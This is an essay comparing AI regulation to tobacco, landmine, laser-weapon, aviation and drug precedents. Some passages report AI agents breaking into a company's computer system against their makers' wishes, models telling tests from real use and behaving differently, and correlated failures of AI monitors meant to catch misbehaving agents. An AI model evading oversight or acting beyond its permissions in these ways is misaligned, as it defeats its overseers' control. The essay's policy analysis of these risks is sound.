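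Lawsuits can teach companies to put less in writing. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns engineers against putting safety worries in emails, because an opposing lawyer may read them to a jury. Axios expects lawyers at AI companies to push for less candour, since the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence against themselves. Those lawyers will also argue that frequent warnings show how seriously the companies took the danger. Lawsuits alone could therefore make AI companies more like tobacco companies. Laws that require risk assessments, as Casper and colleagues propose, would reduce the problem, because a company can't avoid creating a record that it has to file.

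Rules on conflicts of interest partly transfer from tobacco to AI. Rules that require officials to publish their meetings with companies, and researchers to declare who funds them, are cheap and work wherever a company makes money from a decision, whatever it sells. Birhane and colleagues recommend such rules, borrowed from work on tobacco, and also want declarations of interest at conferences on AI's effects on society.

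The stricter rule in the tobacco treaty's guidelines, that governments should have as little contact with the industry as possible, transfers poorly to AI. It assumes that the interests of tobacco companies and public health can never be reconciled, and health officials do not need a cigarette maker's help to understand lung cancer. But an official who wants to know whether a new model can help build a weapon needs the developer to provide access to it, and often to explain how it works, so refusing contact would leave governments knowing less.

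### Who could be made to pay

Lawsuits for damages work quite well for harm to chatbot users, because each case has an identifiable victim and a transcript. Under consumer protection law, a false claim about safety can be illegal even if it hurt no one. Neither approach helps with the catastrophes that most worry AI safety campaigners. Nobody can sue for compensation before a catastrophe, because there is no victim yet, and afterwards there might be no court, or no company with enough money to pay.

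The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages to make companies pay for the disasters they risked as well as the harm they did. Suppose an AI agent causes $1 million of damage, and the jury decides that the same incident had a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people. If courts value a life at $10 million, the possible loss is $10 trillion, and multiplying that by the 1 in 100,000 chance gives $100 million. The company would pay $101 million in total, which would give it a strong reason to be careful.

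This would give small incidents some of the force that the states' medical bills had against tobacco. But the size of the extra payment depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. If the jury thought the chance was one in a billion, the payment would be $10,000. The Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, so legislators would have to change the law, and courts might still find the new law unconstitutional.

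Making the product more expensive is also harder with AI. After the 1998 settlement, small cigarette makers that had not signed it undercut the ones that had, and the states responded with laws that made the small companies set money aside too. The states could enforce these laws because every packet had to pass through a wholesaler or a shop. An American court could raise the cost of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, but customers could then download a Chinese open-weight model without going through a wholesaler or a shop. A settlement with the leading companies would therefore affect their behavior but might not reduce the use of risky AI.

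### Is there a safe amount?

Tobacco campaigners eventually stopped asking for safer cigarettes and asked people to quit smoking. That made sense because smoking kills up to half of those who keep doing it, its main benefit is relief from a craving it created, and every cigarette does some harm even when used as intended. Some countries now want to end sales completely. Since November 2025 the Maldives has banned tobacco for everyone born from 2007 onwards.

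Most uses of AI are nothing like smoking. People use it to write software, translate letters and look for new drugs, and the same model may do all three. Adopting the whole tobacco frame means treating customers as addicts and any researcher who accepts access to a model as corrupted. This is unfair to most of them and alienates people who might support safety rules.

The tobacco frame fits narrower products better. A chatbot that a company presents to children as a friend and designs to keep them talking has a lot in common with a cigarette advertised by a cartoon camel. But one reason for the age limit on cigarettes may not apply to chatbots. Nearly nine in ten adult daily smokers first tried a cigarette before they were 18, so keeping cigarettes from teenagers prevents most lifelong addictions. Nobody knows yet whether children who grow attached to a chatbot stay attached as adults. Age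 is also harder to check on a website than in a shop, as the dispute over OpenAI's age ratings suggests. Still, a ban on companion chatbots for 12-year-olds would let hospitals and programmers keep using AI, so it could be justified on much weaker evidence than a ban on AI would need.

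## Can dangerous AI be banned the way landmines were?

Some campaigners want governments to ban whole kinds of AI. Their favorite precedent is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which most governments agreed to but the most powerful ones refused. It is the best-known success of humanitarian disarmament, campaigning to ban a weapon because of the suffering it causes.

### How landmines became shameful

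For most of the twentieth century, armies treated landmines as ordinary defensive equipment. Mines were legal, and officers thought they could not do without them. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) describe how campaigners changed that, and compare the campaigns against landmines, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons to see which tactics suit which weapon.

The landmine campaigners began by documenting injuries. The Red Cross and a few small human rights and refugee organisations collected figures, many from field hospitals, that showed for the first time how many people mines injured and in how many countries. Photographs showed people who had lost limbs, and survivors campaigned themselves. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs to a mine, accepted the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize on the movement's behalf. Other reports covered the economic harm,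 such as the cost of clearing fields that nobody could farm and the wages survivors lost.

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and it grew to more than a thousand groups. It published lists of which governments supported a ban and which opposed one. The aim was to stigmatise landmines so that a government would lose respect by using or selling them.

To build that stigma, the landmine campaigners borrowed a frame of their own. They likened mines to weapons of mass destruction, on the grounds that both threaten large numbers of people, kill indiscriminately and tend to escape control. A mine kills one or two people at a time, so the comparison was a stretch as far as scale goes. But many people object to chemical weapons because nobody can aim a cloud of gas at soldiers alone, and mines really did share that feature. The campaigners were less careful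 with their data. Rosert and Sauer note that they presented civilians as the likeliest victims although the figures pointed the other way. (Later counts have found that most recorded victims are civilians.)

Mines were also fairly easy to give up. A 1996 study for the Red Cross looked at 26 conflicts and found little sign that mines had decided any of them. The treaty covers only mines that go off when a person touches or approaches them, so armies could keep anti-tank mines and mines that a soldier sets off by hand.

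Governments first dealt with mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty whose members add a protocol for each weapon they agree to restrict. Members decide by consensus, and in 1996 they agreed only to weak limits on mines. That October Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, invited every willing government to return to Ottawa within 14 months and sign a complete ban. Only governments that supported a ban could vote on the text, and a two-thirds majority was enough if they could not all agree. China, India and Russia stayed away. The United States took part and tried to weaken the text, but did not sign. In December 1997, 122 governments signed the ban.

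Rosert and Sauer count the landmine ban among the most effective arms control treaties, because even many governments outside it stopped making and selling mines. Recorded casualties fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013. They have since risen to about 17 a day, largely because of wars in which one side never joined the treaty or is not a state. Some European countries have also recently withdrawn over Russian threats (Al-Monitor 2026). Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which had all joined in safer years, were the first members ever to leave. If shame did not keep Finland in the treaty once mines looked useful again, it is unlikely to restrain anyone who thinks that AI will decide the next war.

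### A ban that came before the weapon

The 1995 protocol against blinding lasers comes closer to what AI campaigners want, because governments agreed on it before any army had properly deployed the weapon. It is still the only complete ban that members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have negotiated, and the only modern weapons ban meant to protect soldiers rather than civilians.

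Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A stronger beam can destroy a tank's sensors and burn the eyes of the gunner behind the sight. An attempt to restrict such weapons in the 1970s failed, partly because diplomats had classed them as "future weapons", which seemed less urgent than napalm. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland tried again, this time seeking to restrict only lasers. The Red Cross then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 and lobbied governments privately, without a mass movement or public shaming.

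There were hardly any victims to photograph, but people already understood blindness, and gas had blinded soldiers in the First World War. The experts explained that doctors could not repair the damage and that no artificial eye would restore sight, so armies would send home young men who needed care for life.

Governments still argued over what to prohibit. France and Germany wanted to outlaw blinding as a way of fighting. The United States and Britain wanted to outlaw only weapons designed to blind people permanently, so that a soldier whose range-finder accidentally hurt someone's eyes would not have broken the law. The narrower version was adopted, which let armies keep every laser they were using and give up one they had barely begun to build. The United States first opposed the ban but ended up leading support for it, partly out of self-interest, because a Chinese company was offering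 a portable blinding laser for sale in 1995 and pilots depend on their eyes.

The laser protocol is an encouraging precedent for banning a technology before it hurts people. But it passed by consensus, with American help, so it offers less hope for a ban without the great powers.

### Why "killer robots" are hard to ban

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in 2013 and included 160 organisations in 66 countries by 2020. Many of its staff had worked on mines or cluster munitions, and it closely followed the plan of those earlier campaigns. Campaigners argued that a machine cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. They sought a ban treaty through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and could leave if talks stalled.

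Rosert and Sauer thought this plan was unlikely to produce a treaty because the campaign's argument and demand suited a different kind of weapon. They did not object to its lobbying, experts or alliances, which resembled those of the earlier campaigns and seemed useful.

A landmine is a type of object, whereas autonomy is a behavior that a weapon can show to varying degrees and at different times. Attacking a target involves finding it, fixing its position, tracking it, selecting it and striking it. An operator can control all of these steps in the morning, and the same drone can do them alone in the afternoon after the enemy jams its radio link. The drone looks the same both times. Almost any weapon will soon be able to work this way with a change of software, so a list of autonomous weapons would include nearly every weapon.

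Diplomats have mostly settled on a short definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if it selects and attacks targets by itself. This is too broad. It covers the guns that warships use against incoming missiles, which have fired without waiting for a human for decades and which nobody is campaigning to remove. It also covers the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it, and arguably landmines.

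Campaigners against autonomous weapons also can't point to a distinctive injury. Mines take off legs and lasers blind, but an autonomous drone leaves the same wounds as a piloted one. In 2020 there were no pictures of victims at all. The name "killer robots" got the press interested, usually with a picture of the Terminator, but it also let opponents reply that diplomats were wasting their time on science fiction.

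A more serious weakness of the legal argument is that better engineering may undermine it. Suppose that drones with human operators hit civilians by mistake in 10 of every 100 strikes, and autonomous drones do so in 30. The rule that armies must distinguish civilians from soldiers is then a good reason to ban the autonomous ones. But if better software cuts their mistakes to 5, the same rule becomes a reason to remove the operators. Mines could not improve like that, because a mine explodes whoever steps on it. Even opponents of autonomous weapons accept that an army could use them lawfully in some circumstances, such as against ships on the open sea. These weapons would always violate a requirement of meaningful human control, but that is not yet a binding rule.

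### The three changes

Rosert and Sauer recommended that the campaign change its argument, its demand and its approach to the forum.

Campaigners have been urged to rest the case against autonomous weapons on human dignity. On this view, letting a machine decide that someone should die is wrong, however accurate the machine is, because it treats the person as an object. Better technology would not defeat this argument. It also matches what people tell pollsters, since opponents of autonomous weapons mostly say that such weapons cross a moral line. But war already kills people whom nobody has looked at. A gunner who shells a map square doesn't know who is in it, and few people think this offends human dignity more than a rifle shot does. Advocates can answer that the gunner at least decided to attack that place at that moment, and can be tried for it. That is a good answer, though it seems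 to be as much about responsibility as about dignity.

One proposed alternative to a ban is a duty to keep weapons under meaningful human control. Because the duty would apply to every weapon and tell commanders what people must always do, a treaty would not have to define which machines it covers, though it would still have to define "meaningful". In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds approving each target that a computer had suggested, which the army disputed. A treaty would have to settle whether 20 seconds amounts to control.

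The campaign had begun to adopt this idea by the time the article appeared, and diplomats followed. The draft they discussed in March 2026 proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to Al-Monitor. The extra words leave an army a lot of room to decide what the context allows.

Finally, Rosert and Sauer advised against leaving the CCW for a separate treaty. Theory suggests that a new norm spreads by itself once about a third of all states support it, including some influential ones, and in 2020 only 30 states supported a ban. Canada led the landmine process and Norway led the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, but no government had taken that role for autonomous weapons. Rosert and Sauer instead suggested challenging the CCW's habit of deciding by consensus, which its text doesn't strictly require, and asking for majority votes.

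### Geneva, November 2026

Support grew a great deal over the next six years. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that during one week of talks in 2026, the number of states ready to start negotiating on the draft text rose from over 40 to over 70 after a group of African states joined. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the CCW's 128 members among them, just over half. Human Rights Watch (2026) called this a record, although the expert group's final report in September was "significantly watered down".

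The CCW's members met in Geneva in the third week of November to decide what to do with it. In a video message, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked them for a binding treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating one. Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that week that supported the proposal or were open to it.

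Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, so the talks had to continue informally (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before. European diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey resisted binding rules too. France wanted both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument", which could be binding or non-binding.

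Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes to the text.

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | To negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | To negotiate a "framework protocol", which would mostly spell out existing law |
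| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | To negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | To "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia objected even to the 2:00 version, reportedly because its delegates had no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the governments that wanted a treaty gave way because they were afraid of going home with nothing. A group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and the members will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The previous mandate, which the United Nations (2025) reproduces, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". After three years of talks, the mandate has moved from the elements of an instrument to an instrument.

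The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement to hold more talks a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but granted that others might see it less favorably. A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* thought that a binding protocol "remains a possibility". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

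### Was it the argument or the veto?

The outcome in Geneva fits the forecast that the campaign's strategy would not produce a treaty there, but that does not prove that the reasoning behind it was right. Rosert and Sauer blamed partly the poor fit between the argument and the weapon, and partly the consensus rule. The rule was clearly to blame in Geneva, where a handful of governments blocked what about a hundred wanted.

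There is less evidence against the argument. Support rose from 30 states to between 70 and 98, which would be surprising if the campaign had the wrong message. However, the figures are not strictly comparable, since calling for a ban is a stronger commitment than being open to negotiations. The campaign had also started to ask for human control by then, so its success may even count in favour of the advice. When the talks broke down, Russia was objecting to the word "negotiate", which a perfect definition of an autonomous weapon would not have resolved.

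Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and the drafts moved towards text that would only "clarify" or "codify" that law. Campaigners invite this argument when they base their case on the rule that attacks must distinguish civilians from soldiers. Landmine campaigners could answer it by showing that a buried mine cannot make that distinction, whichever army lays it. Nobody can show that software is incapable of it, so a government can plausibly promise to use autonomous weapons lawfully.

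Great-power refusal does not fully explain why dangerous AI hasn't been banned, because the United States, Russia and China also refused the landmine treaty. In 1996 the willing governments went ahead without them, whereas in 2026 the willing governments accepted two more years of talks.

Løvold writes that governments that are serious about protecting people will have to do it elsewhere, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained in ABC News that this would be the 14th year of talking. Campaigners also say that armies have already tested or used such weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, which would answer the charge that they are science fiction. Two of the obstacles from 2020 have shrunk as well. More than 64 states, about a third of the world's total, are now ready to negotiate, while only 25 supported the declaration that began the cluster munitions process. The seven sponsors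 include three European countries.

Majority voting inside the CCW looks less useful than it did. A two-thirds vote would need 86 of the 128 members, which the campaign might get if nearly every "open" state voted yes. But a protocol binds only the states that ratify it, so Russia and the United States would stay outside it, as they would with a separate treaty. A vote would avoid the work of building a new forum, but Russia might respond by leaving the CCW and dropping its remaining obligations under it.

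A treaty without the main producers would probably restrain autonomous weapons less than the landmine treaty restrained mines. Governments outside the landmine treaty changed their behaviour partly because others could catch them. A mine in the ground is plainly a mine, and experts can often tell which country made it. After a drone strike, nobody outside the army that launched it can be sure whether a person or a program chose the target, so a government accused of using an autonomous weapon can simply deny it and is hard to shame.

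### Three ways to prohibit superintelligence

Campaigners against the most powerful AI have borrowed the landmine campaign's demand for a ban, but not most of its method. In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on a set of prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its examples include giving AI command of nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons, AI that passes itself off as human, and AI that copies itself without permission. A month later the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which well over 100,000 people have signed. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal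 department for AI. Congress has not passed it.

Under the 2025 statement, the prohibition would end once there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, along with strong public support. Landmine campaigners rejected conditions of this kind. When the United States argued in the 1990s that mines that switch themselves off after a while were safe enough to keep, campaigners opposed the exception because it would have weakened the stigma against mines. The conditions make the AI statement less morally clear, but they help attract signatures from people who want most of what AI has to offer. That is probably the right choice for a technology that might one day be safe.

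#### Can anyone say what the ban covers?

Superintelligence has the same problem as autonomy, but to a greater extent. Being better than people is a matter of degree, and being better at one task isn't enough to justify a ban, since AI already beats everyone at chess and nobody wants to ban chess programs. A developer might also find out that a model had crossed the line only after training it.

The laser protocol bans weapons based on what their designers intended. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly allows chlorine for cleaning water and prohibits it for killing people. A test of intent could cover the several companies that openly say they intend to build superintelligence, though they could stop saying so. The larger difficulty is that superintelligence could be dangerous even if nobody intends harm. A chemist who makes chlorine for a waterworks has done nothing dangerous, but people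 who want to ban superintelligence fear it most when its makers mean well and lose control of it, and a ban on bad intentions would not address that danger.

The bill's "precursor" traits are a better answer. They resemble chemical controls, which list the ingredients of nerve gas as well as the gas. If legislators ban the traits that come before superintelligence, they don't have to recognise it when it arrives. But they have to draw the line early, and so close to ordinary products that Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. That month Casar gave priority to a narrower measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI. It restricts what a company does rather than how capable its model is, though companies approach that line gradually too.

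Most of the red lines are easier to write down. "No AI may launch a nuclear weapon" is about as clear as "no mines". Lines against particular uses also work more like the laser protocol, since governments can prohibit the use and keep the technology. The line against AI copying itself is the hard one, because a model might do so against its developer's wishes, and the developer can promise only to take precautions.

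Rosert and Sauer's advice about duties also applies to superintelligence. A government could leave "superintelligence" undefined and require any developer of a very capable model to show that people can monitor it and shut it down. The 2025 statement already comes close to this, since it combines a prohibition with the condition that superintelligence be controllable, which is a duty of human control.

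#### Nobody to photograph

Superintelligence does not exist, so it has no survivors to testify for a ban, and if the worst forecasts are right it would leave none. The people who can testify are the families of chatbot users who died. Some of them have spoken to Congress, and their stories are good arguments for rules on chatbots but a poor fit for a ban on superintelligence.

Here the ban on blinding lasers is the most helpful precedent for advocates. The Red Cross won it with almost no blinded soldiers to point to, but it could rely on everyone's idea of what blindness is like. People have no comparable experience of a machine that outwits them at everything, so campaigners have to describe the harm before anyone will fear it. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents may help, because it gives the public a real case of AI doing something its makers had tried to prevent, even if the target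 was a company's computer system.

#### What people would have to do without

Armies could replace landmines with fences, sensors and guards. The Future of Life Institute similarly argues that narrower AI tools can find new medicines without the danger of superintelligence. If so, governments would be giving up something nobody has yet, which should be easier than giving up a weapon they already have.

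That is true of the end product, but much less true of the steps towards it. A pause on advanced development, as in the Sanders and Casar bill, would stop improvements that customers are waiting to buy. Nobody has shown how much of the promised medicine and science would come from narrow tools. Red lines against particular uses require giving up far less. A government loses very little by keeping AI away from its launch codes, and a chatbot still works if it has to disclose that it is a chatbot.

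#### A treaty of the willing

The method of gathering willing governments worked for landmines but mostly hasn't for nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 governments voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, after a campaign that borrowed the landmine approach and also won a Nobel Prize. No state that has nuclear weapons has joined, and none has dismantled a warhead because of the treaty. The landmine treaty worked because dozens of countries had made, sold and laid mines, so every new member removed some of the problem. Nearly all frontier AI comes from the United States and China, so if every other country joined a treaty against superintelligence, its members would have almost nothing to dismantle, as happened with the nuclear treaty.

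Willing governments have two kinds of leverage that nuclear campaigners lacked. The first is over hardware. A treaty that bound the Netherlands and South Korea, which supply the chip-printing machines and much of the memory, could slow every frontier developer. But both countries rely on the United States for their defence, and South Korea was among the governments that resisted binding rules in Geneva on a much smaller matter. The second is access to large markets. The European Union has prohibited several uses of AI since February 2025, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and any company that sells there must comply even if its own government disagrees. This can enforce red lines on products, but not on a model that a company trains in Texas and keeps for its own use.

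The Sanders and Casar bill takes the opposite approach and starts with the country that has the leading AI companies. If it passed, it would immediately achieve more than a treaty signed by a hundred other governments. It would also leave China free to continue, which will be its opponents' main objection.

Advocates can fairly reply that a ban on superintelligence needs the agreement of only two governments and the few companies under them, whereas the landmine campaign had to persuade over a hundred governments because mines were everywhere. Stigma may also affect companies more than it does defence ministries. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016, although the United States had never joined the treaty against them. Orders had fallen, and many investors refused to hold shares in companies that made cluster bombs. Google dropped a Pentagon contract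 in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested.

These cases are limited precedents for AI, though, because cluster bombs were a tiny part of Textron's sales, while frontier models are the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 Google deleted its public promise not to build AI for weapons.

The best argument for a ban on superintelligence appeals to self-interest, unlike the campaign against landmines. Mines mostly hurt other people, so campaigners had to shame governments. Advocates of a superintelligence ban say the technology would endanger whoever built it first, in which case protecting itself is reason enough for a government to refuse. That was roughly the American position on blinding lasers by 1995, when the Pentagon could see that other armies would soon be able to point them at its own pilots. American officers already knew what a laser does to an eye, but officials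 in Washington and Beijing have no such knowledge of superintelligence, and many still expect it to be a weapon that obeys them.

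## Would other comparisons, or none, serve advocates better?

Each of the five frames fits AI in some ways but not others, and several differ from AI in whatever made the original remedy work. Advocates could look for a better comparison or argue about AI directly.

### The case for giving up analogies

Some critics of AI analogies object to more than the nuclear and tobacco comparisons. People who warn about AI have also likened it to an alien species, a sorcerer's apprentice and an actress hidden behind a role. Each image suggests how future AI will behave, and listeners can easily mistake the suggestion for a finding. "Alien" suggests a mind that shares no history with humans and may want something quite different, but developers train today's models on human writing and reward them for being helpful. Nobody knows how much of that influence will last as the systems get more capable, so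 calling them alien assumes an answer without evidence.

People also tend to choose the comparison that suits their conclusion. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, once compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be sweet when small and maul its keeper when grown. Someone who expected AI to turn out well could compare it to a golden retriever, which stays sweet as it grows. The chimpanzee shows that a good upbringing can fail, but not that this is likely with AI. Anyone with evidence that it is likely could present that evidence without the comparison.

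Opponents can answer the campaigners' comparisons with their own. If AI is like the bomb because it is powerful and dangerous, it is also like electricity, which killed people in its early years, before wiring codes and insurers' inspectors made it safe enough for every home. An advocate who wants to use history as evidence would have to list the dangerous technologies that governments have tried to restrict, including handguns and encryption, and count how often the restrictions worked, because citing only the successes proves very little.

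The usual reply to the suggestion that advocates avoid comparisons is that people will make them anyway. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so anyone who tries to imagine one has to start from familiar things. Optimists who predict that AI systems will grow up among people, learn their customs and become their friends are also describing something very like children, and they get the comfort of that comparison without having to defend it. Even expecting future AI to behave like today's chatbots is a comparison. It may be riskier than comparing AI to an alien, because it sounds like simple extrapolation.

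A rule against analogies would mostly favour the ones that nobody notices. It is more useful to test each comparison, like a borrowed remedy, on the feature its point depends on. Physics textbooks compare light to waves on a string, and students don't object that light and string differ in other ways. An advocate can name the shared feature and the best rival comparison, then give a reason for preferring the first. Used this way, a comparison supplies ideas to check, much as Hatz found that the nuclear precedent supplies concepts and warnings even where its remedies fail. Campaigners might also lose less than they fear by giving up analogies, since a single comparison probably moves opinion by only a few points.

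### Four precedents at once

Advocates can also make comparisons less misleading by using several and specifying when each applies. Vermeer does this in the RAND study of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption software and genetic engineering, all of which influential people were already proposing as models for AI. The study compares them on four features. The last two columns of the table below extend the comparison to AI as it stood in late 2026.

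| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Frontier AI | Year-old open-weight AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least for hacking |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Falling over time | No | No | Yes | No, anyone can copy it |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, chips | Hardly any |

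Vermeer then describes three possible futures for AI. If it is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that inspectors can monitor, something like the IAEA might work. If it poses little risk, governments could treat it like the early internet. The US National Science Foundation funded and ran the main network in the 1980s, encouraged commercial customers and privatised it in 1995, while engineers wrote the technical standards in open discussion. This left the government with less control. When American officials later asked the engineers' standards body to make lawful surveillance easier, it refused because the change would have weakened security for everyone.

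In the third future, AI is dangerous but cheap to build. Here Vermeer prefers the genetic engineering model, in which trusted bodies such as the National Academies turn researchers' shared norms into guidelines, and warns against the encryption model. American restrictions on exporting encryption failed to stop determined users, and American software companies lost customers to foreign competitors that had no such rules. Developers also built deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption into their products. Researchers were still finding the resulting security holes in 2015, and in 2023 they found more in a radio standard that emergency services use. A government that held back AI models able to find software flaws could similarly leave hospitals and small businesses with weaker defences.

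The encryption controls worked best while the people affected accepted them. In 1979 the National Security Agency, which had failed to stop academic research on codes, agreed with the academics on a limited review. Agreement broke down once banks and online shops needed strong encryption and the government made decisions without them. Vermeer concludes that a moratorium on AI will probably fail unless people first agree on the risks, though an incident that made catastrophic risk obvious could change that.

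AI now fits all of these futures at once, though the study presents them as alternatives. A new frontier model belongs in the first, a program that translates letters in the second, and a hacking model that anyone can download in the third. A dangerous ability can move from the first to the third in less than a year, so hardware controls have to take effect before that happens. The table also makes genetic engineering look safer than it was, because Vermeer treats biological weapons as a separate subject and so does not count genetic engineering as dual use. But when the Soviet government let five of its scientists attend the Asilomar meeting in 1975, it was already setting up a secret programme to apply the new techniques to weapons.

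### Aeroplanes and medicines

Few dangerous products are ever banned or covered by a treaty. Regulators let companies sell the rest under conditions, and this approach is most developed in aviation and medicine.

#### Reporting near misses

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew almost flew into a Virginia hillside after misunderstanding their clearance to land. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake near the same place, and all 92 people on board died. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a scheme to share such warnings with everyone. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has collected the reports and removed the names since 1976. The FAA waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, but not for accidents or crimes. The scheme has received more than two million reports.

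Aviation incident reporting works because thousands of crews fly the same routes and aircraft and can learn from one crew's mistake. AI is similar, since millions of customers use the same model and rival developers test their models in similar ways. But pilots usually notice that they have nearly crashed, whereas OpenAI took days to notice the July break-in. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve, because there are so few frontier developers that competitors could probably guess which one a report came from. And the July incident would not have qualified for the kind of immunity the FAA offers, because breaking into a computer system is a crime.

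#### Permission to sell

A drug company tests a new medicine in the laboratory, gets permission to try it on people, and then usually runs three rounds of increasingly large trials. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Since 1962 American companies have also had to show that a drug works. Critics have long complained of a "drug lag" in which patients wait for treatments that would help them, a complaint *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) mentions in its critique of borrowed models for AI.

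This system needs a stable product, a stated use and a test that everyone accepts. A pill sold five years after the trial contains the same molecule. An AI developer could match that by freezing a model's weights and asking for a new review before changing them. But customers also connect models to browsers, databases and other copies of the model, and a model that is harmless in conversation may be dangerous with tools. Congress has partly addressed the problem of updates for AI in medical devices by letting makers get planned changes approved in advance. That is manageable for a program that only reads mammograms, but a general-purpose model has no stated use to test it against.

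AI also lacks agreed tests. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time it would take a person. According to Understanding AI, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability.

Even good tests can miss rare harms. If n trials produce no harm, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is roughly 5%. A drug trial with 3,000 patients and no case of a side effect can therefore rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000. A chatbot that passed 3,000 safety tests might still go wrong in up to a million of every billion conversations. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. That assumption is less safe for AI models than for drugs, because models have got better at telling tests from real use and may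 behave differently in each.

Permission to sell would also come too late to prevent accidents during testing, such as the July break-in. The better model is the permission a drug company needs before it tests a medicine on people.

#### The safety case

Some systems are too dangerous to test until they fail. Airliner designers have to show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, or 114,000 years. That is too long to test, so they argue from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. A safety case is a documented argument of this kind, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made offshore oil companies write safety cases after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed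 167 people. The British AI Security Institute has worked on safety cases for AI.

That calculation depends mostly on the assumption of independence, which is hard to justify for AI. Suppose a company uses two AI monitors to catch a misbehaving agent, and each misses 1 case in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same case about 1 time in 10,000. If the company trained both on similar data, they may overlook the same things, and both could miss close to 1 case in 100.

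People can also write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, an inquiry found that its safety case had started from the assumption that the aircraft was safe. A regulator that relies on the manufacturer has the same weakness. The FAA let Boeing's own staff do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people before governments grounded it in 2019.

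The closest thing to a safety case for frontier AI is a series of reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on AI that automates research and did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the risk had been low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Encouragingly, an outsider could examine the argument and disagree in public. But METR can't take a model out of service the way the FAA can ground an aircraft. In METR's related *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

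Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues object that licensing and safety cases assume experts can specify and contain risks in advance, which is doubtful for systems that adapt and interact. This is a good reason not to expect a safety case to cover every risk. A company can still make a narrower case by showing that its model is too weak to do a particular harm, but that argument will stop working as models improve.

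*What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) uses aviation history to advise AI companies on publicity. It reports that by the 1930s airlines avoided advertisements showing mountains or night flights because these made people think of crashes. Amodei, by contrast, keeps bringing up danger. The advice may help to sell AI, but airlines can leave crashes out of their advertisements because the law makes them report safety problems to regulators.

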